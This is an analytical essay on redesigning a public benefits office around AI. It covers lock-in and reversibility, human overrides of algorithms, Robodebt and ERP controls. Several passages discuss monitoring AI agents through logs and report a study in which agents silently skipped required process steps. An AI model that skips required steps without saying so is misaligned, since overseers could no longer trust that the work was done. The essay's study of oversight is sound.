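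A test that changes one fact can miss discrimination that works through other facts. If the office removes country of birth from the file, the test will find nothing, but the system may still refuse more claims that contain foreign payslips. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose looking instead for decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone considered group membership. Researchers can apply that measure to human decisions too, so software has less of an advantage here.

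The changed-input test also depends on storage. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require that the training data and every other component of the algorithm be kept, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. An office that rents a language model will rarely have its training data, and it can repeat the test only while the supplier keeps that version available. Still, the office could run 10,000 claims through a model overnight, whereas in the Polish exam 232 people each spent most of a working day on the same file.

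### Automating and informating

The business scholar Shoshana Zuboff studied factories and offices that were moving to computers. In her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, she distinguished two things that information technology can do. It can *automate* work by having a machine do what people did. It can also *informate* work, Zuboff's term for producing information about the work that people can examine. A supermarket scanner, for instance, speeds up the till and also records every sale. Zuboff's website describes the result as a deeper level of transparency for activities that had been partly or completely opaque.

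Burton-Jones explains in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* that Zuboff expected organisations to benefit from this information only if workers learned to interpret it and managers let them use it. Some managers feared for their own authority and used the data to police workers instead. At one site, foremen manipulated the data because they did not trust their managers to interpret it correctly, so the company's records no longer matched what was happening on the floor.

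AI agents can leave far more detailed records than the computers Zuboff studied. A *trace* is a log of what an agent did, including the instructions it received, the tools it used and the work it passed to other agents. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, writes that traces make an organisation's recurring patterns of work "unusually visible", in more detail than researchers can usually get from human organisations. Liu also notes that agents lack the "situated repair" by which people keep a routine working when circumstances change.

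In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) tested what can be learned from such records. They work at SAP, which sells ERP software and so already makes money from standardised processes and controls. They built a simulated coffee shop in which four AI agents handled orders, stock, drinks and refunds. Eighteen practitioners used it to produce 371 cases, some with failures the researchers had deliberately caused. The team then applied *process mining*, which reconstructs the order of steps from logs and compares it with the intended process.

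The logs showed that an order agent skipped calculating the total. For one group of similar orders, the drinks agent estimated the preparation time for 13 and skipped the estimate for 4. All 17 orders went through, so a manager who checked only finished orders would have missed the difference. This inconsistency contradicts Sunstein's remark in the podcast that algorithms give the same answer every time. His remark holds for software with fixed rules but not for these agents, which ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Newer models may skip fewer steps.

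In a survey afterwards, 83% of the practitioners reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency. The study did not measure whether they could catch more errors or make better decisions. Vu and colleagues also note that when a model provides no summary of its reasoning, analysts can tell that an agent departed from the process but not why.

### Writing down what staff know

AI agents need information about an organisation's conventions, which gives employers a new reason to document the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 "skills" that Yahoo, Bakal's employer, wrote for its software agents. In Bakal's design, a skill sets out a task's purpose, steps, tools and limits, and includes scripts that check the work against the company's standards. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week.

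Written instructions help with monitoring because a reviewer can read them and, if the organisation keeps old versions, see what changed and when. Vu and colleagues recommend managing an agent's prompts as carefully as formal process descriptions. But the Yahoo survey measured the engineers' experience, not how many errors they found. Bakal also cites research on 2,303 instruction files for software agents, which found that only 14.5% specified security or governance constraints. The people who wrote these files may have been much better at recording how to do the work than reasons to stop.

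Organisations can also build agents from records of past work. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) describes a method in which designers apply a threshold to the recorded activities and assign the agent those that remain. If a benefits office used this method and dropped every step that occurred in fewer than 1% of claims, the agent's duties would not include a phone call that clerks made once in 300 claims, even if the clerks had logged every call.

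### Correcting a rule and correcting a habit

Suppose 1% of claimants have received a lump sum of back pay, which the law tells the benefits office to ignore. Before the redesign, 20 of the 60 caseworkers wrongly count it as regular income. They handle a third of the 1,200 claims with back pay each year, so they get 400 wrong. To correct this, the office has to notice the mistake, find out which caseworkers make it and persuade each of them to stop. If half of the 20 stop after reading a circular, the others will still make 200 mistakes a year. The office must also go through old files by hand to find the earlier mistakes.

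Suppose the same mistake is in the AI system's written instructions after the redesign. The system gets all 1,080 claims with back pay wrong each year. But once someone notices, the office can change one instruction, search the log for back pay and reopen every affected claim.

The faulty instruction causes 90 wrong decisions a month, while the caseworkers' habit causes about 33. If the office finds the fault after three months, it has 270 decisions to put right and a complete list of them. If it takes three years, it has 3,240 to put right, and many of the claimants affected will have gone without money they needed. A central rule is therefore better for claimants only if somebody finds its faults reasonably quickly.

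Changing the instruction may not be enough, because a language model can apply an instruction too widely or not at all. The office would need to rerun old claims to confirm that the new wording fixes the back pay cases without changing the others. It would also have to correct any stored information that came from the mistake. Liu warns that when several agents share a memory, an error in it can become the basis for all their later work.

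### Getting from records to monitoring

A log is useful only if it records the right things. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence, and that entries in the same format do not necessarily mean the same thing. In the benefits office, "income verified" might mean that the system compared the claim with tax records, or only that the claimant had filled in the income box. A reviewer who saw only this entry on every file could not tell which claims had been checked against tax records.

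Someone also has to read the log. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and most of it is irrelevant to any particular failure. Even at 1,000 words per claim, the benefits office would have 108 million words to read each year. At 200 words a minute, that would take 9,000 hours, which is the full working time of about six people, or half the remaining caseworkers. Software can search the log, but a search, like targeted sampling of files, can miss problems nobody suspects. A second AI system could read everything, but Liu points out that a reviewing agent may share the error it is supposed to find.

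Many companies have not yet arranged for this work. In a Deloitte survey cited by Wang and colleagues, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of AI agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

Finally, whoever reads a log needs to be able to recognise a wrong answer. The workers in Zuboff's study could not trust a number on a screen until they knew what it meant in the plant. One banker compared experienced colleagues to bloodhounds who could smell errors in the old manual records, and said that nobody could sniff the new technology. Caseworkers who have decided thousands of claims use this kind of experience when they read a log. If a redesign stops training caseworkers, the office may have fewer people each year who can interpret its records, even as the records improve.

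### What categories leave out

Writing knowledge down can also change it. In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) argues that experts notice weak signals, such as a subtle loss of coherence, before any formal indicator appears, and that documents and task logs often don't record them. Jarrahi's *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence* warns that standardising work for a machine can remove the social context needed to make sense of that work.

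The benefits office might try to preserve the clerk's unease about round sums by adding a box marked "irregular income: yes/no". The unease was a reason to phone the claimant and ask. A tick doesn't show the next reader how strong the doubt was or what caused it, and the AI system may treat it as a reason to refuse. The Danish caseworkers had a similar worry when they kept "light" and "heavy" out of the files.

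This objection is strongest against plans to replace experts with a written version of what they know. Yuan wants experts to record and check their weak signals over a long period, without reducing the signals to fixed rules, but offers no data on whether this would work. The objection is weaker against keeping records of what experts do. The benefits office could log only that a clerk phoned a claimant and whether the claim changed as a result, so the clerk would not have to classify the hunch behind the call. Managers could then measure how often the calls uncovered a mistake and whether some groups of claimants received fewer of them.

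## The view that institutions adapt and lock-in is overstated

A fault in the benefits office's AI system matters less if the office can fix it or stop using the system. Some economists think institutions usually can, because when people know of a better arrangement, someone stands to gain by switching to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, which gives them time to notice problems and keep people in charge.

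### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with the standard QWERTY layout, although August Dvorak had patented a much better one in 1936. Typists did not learn Dvorak's layout because few machines had it, and manufacturers made few such machines because typists did not know the layout. David repeated a claim from a US Navy study that retraining a typist on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days.

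Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse. Their magazine article *Typing Errors* (1996) examines the Navy's 1944 report on retraining typists. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

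A later test for the US General Services Administration was closer to the decision an employer faces. Ten government typists practised Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Earle Strong, who ran the test, concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. The government decided in 1956 to stay with QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023). A test with ten experienced typists in each group cannot show which layout is better for beginners, but studies of hand and finger movements found that the layouts differed by only a few percentage points.

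QWERTY may even have been a very good choice for the first typewriters, in which the metal bars carrying neighbouring letters could jam if a typist struck them in quick succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would create this risk 146 times in 145,000 words with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Modern keyboards have no bars to jam, so QWERTY has outlived that advantage. Computer users can now change layouts without buying anything, but few do.

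This evidence discredits a favourite example of lock-in but does not prove that lock-in is rare. It also suggests that a convincing example would need proof that the alternative was better by enough to justify switching.

### Lasting choices, unlucky choices and fixable errors

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separate three situations that writers on path dependence often treat as one.

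| Their term | Meaning | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree path dependence | An early choice lasts, and it does no harm | The office keeps the AI system because it decides claims well |
| Second-degree path dependence | A choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | The system has a fault that no earlier test could have found, and going back would cost more than it gained |
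| Third-degree path dependence | People know of a better option they could achieve, but do not take it | Going back would gain €2 million and cost €1.02 million, and managers know this but keep the system |

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that harmless persistence and unlucky choices are common, but they doubt that fixable errors are. They count switching costs as real costs, so in their view an institution that keeps its current arrangements because switching is too expensive is behaving sensibly.

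This explains part of their disagreement with the pessimists. In the earlier example, the benefits office was locked in by year 5, when a slow return to human work would gain it €2 million but cost €3.21 million. Liebowitz and Margolis would see no error in staying, but they would ask whether managers could have foreseen the problem when letting the caseworkers go. If so, the error was avoidable, even though it is now too expensive to undo. Their argument is therefore compatible with planning a way back before a redesign.

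They expect fixable errors to be rare because anyone who sees a better option can profit by helping others switch to it. The owner of a better technology, for example, can sell it cheaply to early customers and earn the money back from later ones. Their main example is the video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was outselling Beta in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Most people who bought a VHS machine in those years were probably choosing their first recorder, however, so they had no old tapes to replace.

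A private insurer that regretted its redesign might face similar pressure. If its AI system refused valid claims, a rival with experienced staff could win its customers, and a staffing firm could make money by hiring out trained claims handlers. People who depend on the benefits office, by contrast, cannot take their claims to a competitor. They suffer most of the harm from wrong refusals and would gain the most from reversal, but they cannot fund the extra caseworkers, whom the ministry would have to pay for. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge this limit to their evidence: "In nonmarket contexts less is known."

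Switching is also harder when several organisations have to do it together. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railways, which are reluctant to change their track width unless neighbouring lines do the same. A benefits office whose decisions feed into other agencies' computers has a similar problem, although a government that controls all the agencies can order them to change together.

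### Why organisations change slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into four stages: researchers develop methods, companies turn them into products, early users try them, and people and organisations adapt. A better model speeds up the first stage, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to retrain staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators.

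The essay predicts that a growing share of people's work will be controlling AI, partly because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be commercially worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, if the law requires an official to approve each refusal of a benefit, that requirement still applies when the model becomes more capable.

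The follow-up keeps the original thesis but clarifies how to test it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would settle whether they are right. They also call the view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they prescribe *resilience*, the ability to respond to unforeseen harms. An office without trained caseworkers or usable records would have little resilience, so their advice gives institutions a reason to keep restructuring reversible.

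Reversal can be hard even when change is slow. One of the follow-up's own examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. An institution that takes decades to replace an old system may be just as slow to replace an AI system. Gradual adoption helps most if the institution finds the AI system's faults before its experienced staff leave.

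### What an institution gives up by staying easy to reverse

Paul David, whose account of QWERTY Liebowitz and Margolis attacked, also explained why rebuilding takes so long. His well-known 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* describes the electrification of American factories, which Rothschild and colleagues also compare with AI. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. For many owners, it did not pay to scrap serviceable buildings and equipment designed for the old system.

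The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, when more factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change, but it also means that factories that could still switch back to steam easily missed most of the gain.

Separate motors did make other changes easier, because an owner could move or repair one machine without stopping the rest. An institution redesigned around AI might likewise get better at adjusting its daily work while losing the ability to return to the way it was organized before.

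The benefits office faces the same trade-off. Suppose each caseworker costs €50,000 a year. Letting 48 go saves €2.4 million a year, before the supplier's fees. Keeping all 48 employed and in practice would allow a quick return to human work, but would use up the whole saving. If the office lets them go, a sudden return to human work in year 5 would take 12 months and cost €3.21 million. If the chance of needing that return is one in ten in any year, the expected cost is €321,000 a year, less than a seventh of the saving.

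On these figures, the office should let the caseworkers go and accept the risk, but the €3.21 million assumes that each undecided claim costs only €20. If the true cost is €240 or more, the expected cost of the risk exceeds the saving. Someone who waits months for the money they live on could easily lose that much. The office could also keep a few caseworkers in reserve.

### The pace of redesign in 2026

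Many firms still fit AI into old ways of working. Wolfe, Choe and Kidd (2025), in *The Architecture of AI Transformation*, call this "paradigmatic lock-in", meaning that firms are stuck in their pre-AI arrangements. They cite a 2025 MIT report in which 95% of organisations saw no measurable effect on profits from generative AI. Their paper is theoretical, and Kidd is head of engineering at Avanade, a technology consultancy that can profit when clients redesign their work. The MIT figures also predate the models of 2026.

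Wolfe and colleagues describe how firms can redesign themselves without planning to. A customer service chatbot first drafts replies for staff, then handles whole categories of enquiry, and eventually replaces a tier of the service. Managers can justify each step as a small gain in efficiency. If change happens this way, a slow pace may not help a firm notice what it is losing, because nobody ever has to decide whether to give up human work.

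Software development is further along. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and said people remained involved. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September. About 88% of changes submitted for merging still needed a human to steer or contribute. The other 12% counted as autonomous because people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

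The 88% figure is good evidence that developers still direct the work, but weaker evidence that they would catch the AI's mistakes. A developer who gives an AI agent three instructions and never reads the code would count toward the 88%. The figure also does not measure how easily DeepMind could return to human-written code, because developers can direct nearly every change and still depend on AI to write nearly all the code.

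That dependence has grown quickly across Google. AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Developers review the code, but Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. That gives a company a reason to review less or hand more of the reviewing to AI.

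Models are improving quickly too. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November 2026. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report, although AI could improve particular models without greatly speeding up research as a whole. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Being wrong about that would not undermine their main argument, which concerns how fast organisations adapt rather than how fast models improve.

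AI's share of Google's new code tripled in less than two years, so slow adoption is no longer a safe assumption for software. Public benefits offices may well change more slowly, because they have to deal with legislation, old databases and decisions that are harder to check. Developers can test much of their code automatically and often build their own tools. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

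Unlike an electric motor, which could not help redesign the factory, AI can do some of the work of reorganising an office. The Decoder reports that AI agents and developers at Google completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Similar help with old databases and procedures could shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. AI could also make reversal easier, for example by drafting an up-to-date manual for returning caseworkers, but the office would still have to find the caseworkers and give them time to practise.

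## What human discretion catches and what it gets wrong

Keeping caseworkers in reserve costs the benefits office money, which is worth spending only if they catch mistakes that matter. Studies of settings where software recommends a decision and a person can override it have produced conflicting results. Staff at a child welfare hotline often made up for a fault in their software, while hiring managers and most bail judges did worse when they overrode the recommendation.

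### A fault in a child welfare tool

Workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case's risk from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", although a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. The county later discovered that a technical fault had distorted some scores by making the tool treat parts of a family's history as zero.

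De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Where the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the investigated families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest, so the call workers had not simply been overcautious.

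The call workers had heard the phone call and could open the county's own records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. This question matters for any redesign that keeps human reviewers but stops training them to decide cases without the tool.

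A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the same software would have produced with correct data. The study therefore tests whether people can make up for bad data, not whether they can outdo a tool that is working properly. Most of the errors were small. The workers corrected many individual cases but do not seem to have found the fault they had in common. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found it if the tool had shown the facts behind each score.

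### Overrides that made decisions worse

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an early abstract of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that managers learned whether each applicant had scored in the highest, middle or lowest group. They could still hire anyone they liked.

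After the hiring test was introduced, new workers stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, hires were worse for those who overruled the test more often. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule a test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know something the test doesn't capture.

Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire, since a manager may knowingly take on an excellent worker who will leave within a year. The managers also had a reason to accept low scorers who could start at once, because their main duty was to fill vacancies. Even so, managers who were good at spotting hidden talent should have had better results than these.

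Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. Their decisions are hard to check because nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved at home. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods to address this problem and applied them to judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The decisions came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

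A court that banned overrides would make better decisions on average but would lose the good overrides its best judges make. It could instead allow overrides only by judges with a good record. However, it would need many decisions by each judge to tell skill from luck, and it still wouldn't know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

A judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation doesn't necessarily agree with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the person commits a crime. A low override rate is therefore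 weak evidence that the software is right.

The value of an override can also depend on the type of case. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised it for products with growing sales and lowered it only for mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may have heard from garages which repairs are becoming common.

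### Second-guessing and finding out

People seem to improve on software when they have relevant information that it lacks, as the call workers did when they opened a family's real records. But extra information is not enough. Hiring managers can meet applicants and judges can see defendants in court, yet most of them still did worse than the software, perhaps because impressions from a short meeting feel like knowledge but don't predict much.

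All these tools date from the 2010s or earlier and were much simpler than current AI, so their accuracy is no guide to how current systems perform. A current model can read case notes and phone transcripts, which leaves fewer facts that only a person knows. It still cannot use a fact that nobody has recorded, unless the office has set it up to contact people and ask.

None of these studies tests anything quite like the clerk's phone call in the benefits office. A manager who hires against a test's recommendation replaces its conclusion with a different one, whereas the clerk phoned the claimant to ask about the round sums before reaching any conclusion. An office could forbid caseworkers to override the AI system and still let them pause a claim to ask a question. The evidence against overrides therefore counts less against checks that gather new facts, the kind Australia removed under Robodebt.

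### What Robodebt removed

Before Robodebt, the Australian welfare department compared the earnings recipients had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The department had the resources to investigate only the 20,000 that looked most serious. For each of those, a compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips or, failing that, asked the employer for pay records.

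| | Earlier process | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | About 20,000 | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Who obtains missing pay records | A compliance officer | The recipient |
| What happens if records stay missing | The officer may average the yearly income, as a last resort | The system averages the yearly income automatically |

Averaging fails when income is uneven. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in all. The student then loses the job, claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no income. If the employer's return lists the student as employed all year, averaging spreads the money over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. The student appears to have failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. An officer with the payslips would see at once that there was no debt.

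By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces this figure from the royal commission's overview. Many people never saw the department's letter because it went to an old address. Others confirmed their yearly income without knowing that the system would average it. The department had deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Glenn describes a woman who received a debt of A$4,386.09 after working irregular hours for several employers. When a staff member reassessed the debt by hand, it fell to A$507.55.

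The old process had a drawback too, since officers never looked at most of the discrepancies and probably missed some people who had been overpaid. But the royal commission thought the 20,000 reviews a year had probably found most of the overpaid money. Because people worked slowly, a bad rule could also do only limited harm. At the old pace, 783,000 reviews would have taken about 39 years.

Having staff do the work did not by itself prevent the mistake. For about a year before the online system, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Recipients who responded could explain themselves to an officer, but many did not respond, and officers no longer had to get records from employers to find out what people had really earned. That duty had protected people under the old process, and it ended before the process was automated.

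### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

Frontline staff also saw the problem with robodebt. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to a supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A year later the head of the department told staff that it had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor replied that the department head had been misled, and later met senior officials, who promised to consider Taylor's suggestions. According to The Canberra Times,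 Taylor retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change.

Human discretion caught the error years before the government stopped it, but it also kept the scheme going. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of the two had intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. The other four had not acted corruptly under the law that the commission applies. The royal commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to respond, but these are of limited use when senior officials do not want to hear the feedback.

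Outside checks also failed for a long time. By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. Glenn investigated and reported in April that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made each decision. He noted that about 20% of the people who made contact had no debt, the same share as under the manual process. That comparison left out everyone who did not respond, and averaging did much of its damage among these people. It also compared carefully chosen high-risk cases with a far larger and less selective group.

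Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the government draft advice that averaging was not lawful, but officials never had it finalised.

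Two court cases in 2019 forced a change. In September the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The royal commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had been apparent since the beginning of 2017, almost three years earlier.

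### What it cost to put Robodebt right

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, a Federal Court judgment. In May 2020, six months after it stopped averaging income, the government announced that it would refund what it had collected and cancel the rest.

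A class action brought recipients a further A$112 million in 2021. After the royal commission uncovered documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more in a settlement that Beach approved in June 2026. Up to A$60 million of that is for administering the payments. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to pay the last individually assessed claims by July 2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

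The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The refunds and the two settlements add up to about A$1.4 billion, so the total probably also includes debts that the government cancelled before collecting them. The government had expected the whole package of welfare measures, of which Robodebt was the largest part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The online system also worked so badly that the government had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

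Robodebt is useful evidence about reversal. The government could stop averaging with an announcement, but it then had to work out, for every past debt, how much had come from averaging and what the person had lost. Robodebt is no evidence that modern AI would make the same mistake, because it used a simple averaging rule.

### Why average accuracy hides rare faults

Studies of overrides mostly measure ordinary decisions, while some of the worst software mistakes are rare. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01. Almost any shop assistant would have questioned those prices, even one who was worse than the algorithm at everyday pricing.

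Suppose the benefits office's AI system gets 3% of its 108,000 decisions wrong in an ordinary year, which is 3,240 mistakes. Caseworkers then review the decisions and override 5,000 of them. In 2,000 cases they correct a mistake, and in the other 3,000 they replace a right decision with a wrong one. The number of mistakes rises to 4,240, and a researcher who studied that year would find that most overrides did harm.

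Now suppose that once in ten years the system loses its connection to the tax records and wrongly refuses an extra 2,700 claims a month. Caseworkers who look at individual claims notice the fault within one month, but without them the office learns of it from appeals after six months.

| Mistakes | AI alone | AI with overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary year | 3,240 | 4,240 |
| Added by one fault | 16,200 | 2,700 |
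| Total over ten years | 48,600 | 45,100 |

Overrides now prevent 3,500 mistakes over the decade, although they do harm in nine years out of ten. The office's average accuracy barely changes, from 95.5% to 95.8%. In general, let *f* be the number of serious faults a year, *S* the number of mistakes that people prevent in each one, and *c* the number of mistakes that their overrides add in an ordinary year. Discretion reduces mistakes when

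*f* × *S* > *c*.

Here *S* is 13,500 and *c* is 1,000, so overrides are worth having if such a fault happens more often than about once in 13 years. An office is unlikely to know that frequency and cannot learn it from a study of ordinary decisions.

The result also depends on how quickly people notice a fault and whether anyone acts on it. If the caseworkers take three months to raise the alarm, the total with overrides rises to 50,500, and the office would have done better without overrides. The Allegheny call workers corrected individual cases, apparently without finding the fault that caused the errors. Taylor found the fault in Robodebt but could not get the scheme stopped.

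Software could catch this fault more cheaply. The extra refusals are 30% of the 9,000 claims the AI system decides each month, so an automatic alert on the refusal rate would go off within days. People have a greater advantage over software when a fault barely changes the totals but is visible in an individual file. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which monitors whether jobseekers attend appointments and look for work, may have been such a case. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that it unlawfully cancelled 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024. That is about 35 a month nationwide. The subtitle of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* gives the cause as "when the law is changed but the system isn't". A caseworker who knew the new law could have spotted the problem in a single file,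 but one who didn't know it would have made the same mistake.

The benefits office could also reduce *c* by letting caseworkers stop a claim to ask for more information, but allowing them to change the decision only when they learn a new fact. They would then spoil far fewer correct decisions. Some claimants would wait longer while a caseworker followed up a false alarm, and the office would still have to pay for enough caseworkers to read the files.

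## What enterprise software did to oversight and reversal

The Allegheny tool and Robodebt each changed how an organisation made one kind of decision. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software affects more of an organisation, because it runs the accounts, purchasing, payroll and personnel records together. Companies and public bodies have been reorganising around it since the 1990s, and researchers and auditors have examined how this affected their controls and how hard the changes were to reverse.

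### One database and a built-in way of working

Without ERP, a council might keep separate systems for purchasing, payroll and accounts, with clerks copying figures from one to another. An ERP system keeps the figures in one shared database. Suppose a school orders chairs. A staff member enters the order, a manager approves it, and the school records the delivery. When the invoice arrives, the software compares it with the order and the delivery record. If all three match, the software schedules the payment and updates the accounts.

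ERP systems usually support two controls that accountants have long relied on. *Segregation of duties* means no single person can carry out every step of a payment, so an employee cannot invent a supplier, approve its invoice and send it money. *Bank reconciliation* means matching the organisation's accounts with its bank statement. If a household pays £150 in local tax and the council fails to match the payment to the right account, the money is in the bank but the household still appears to owe it.

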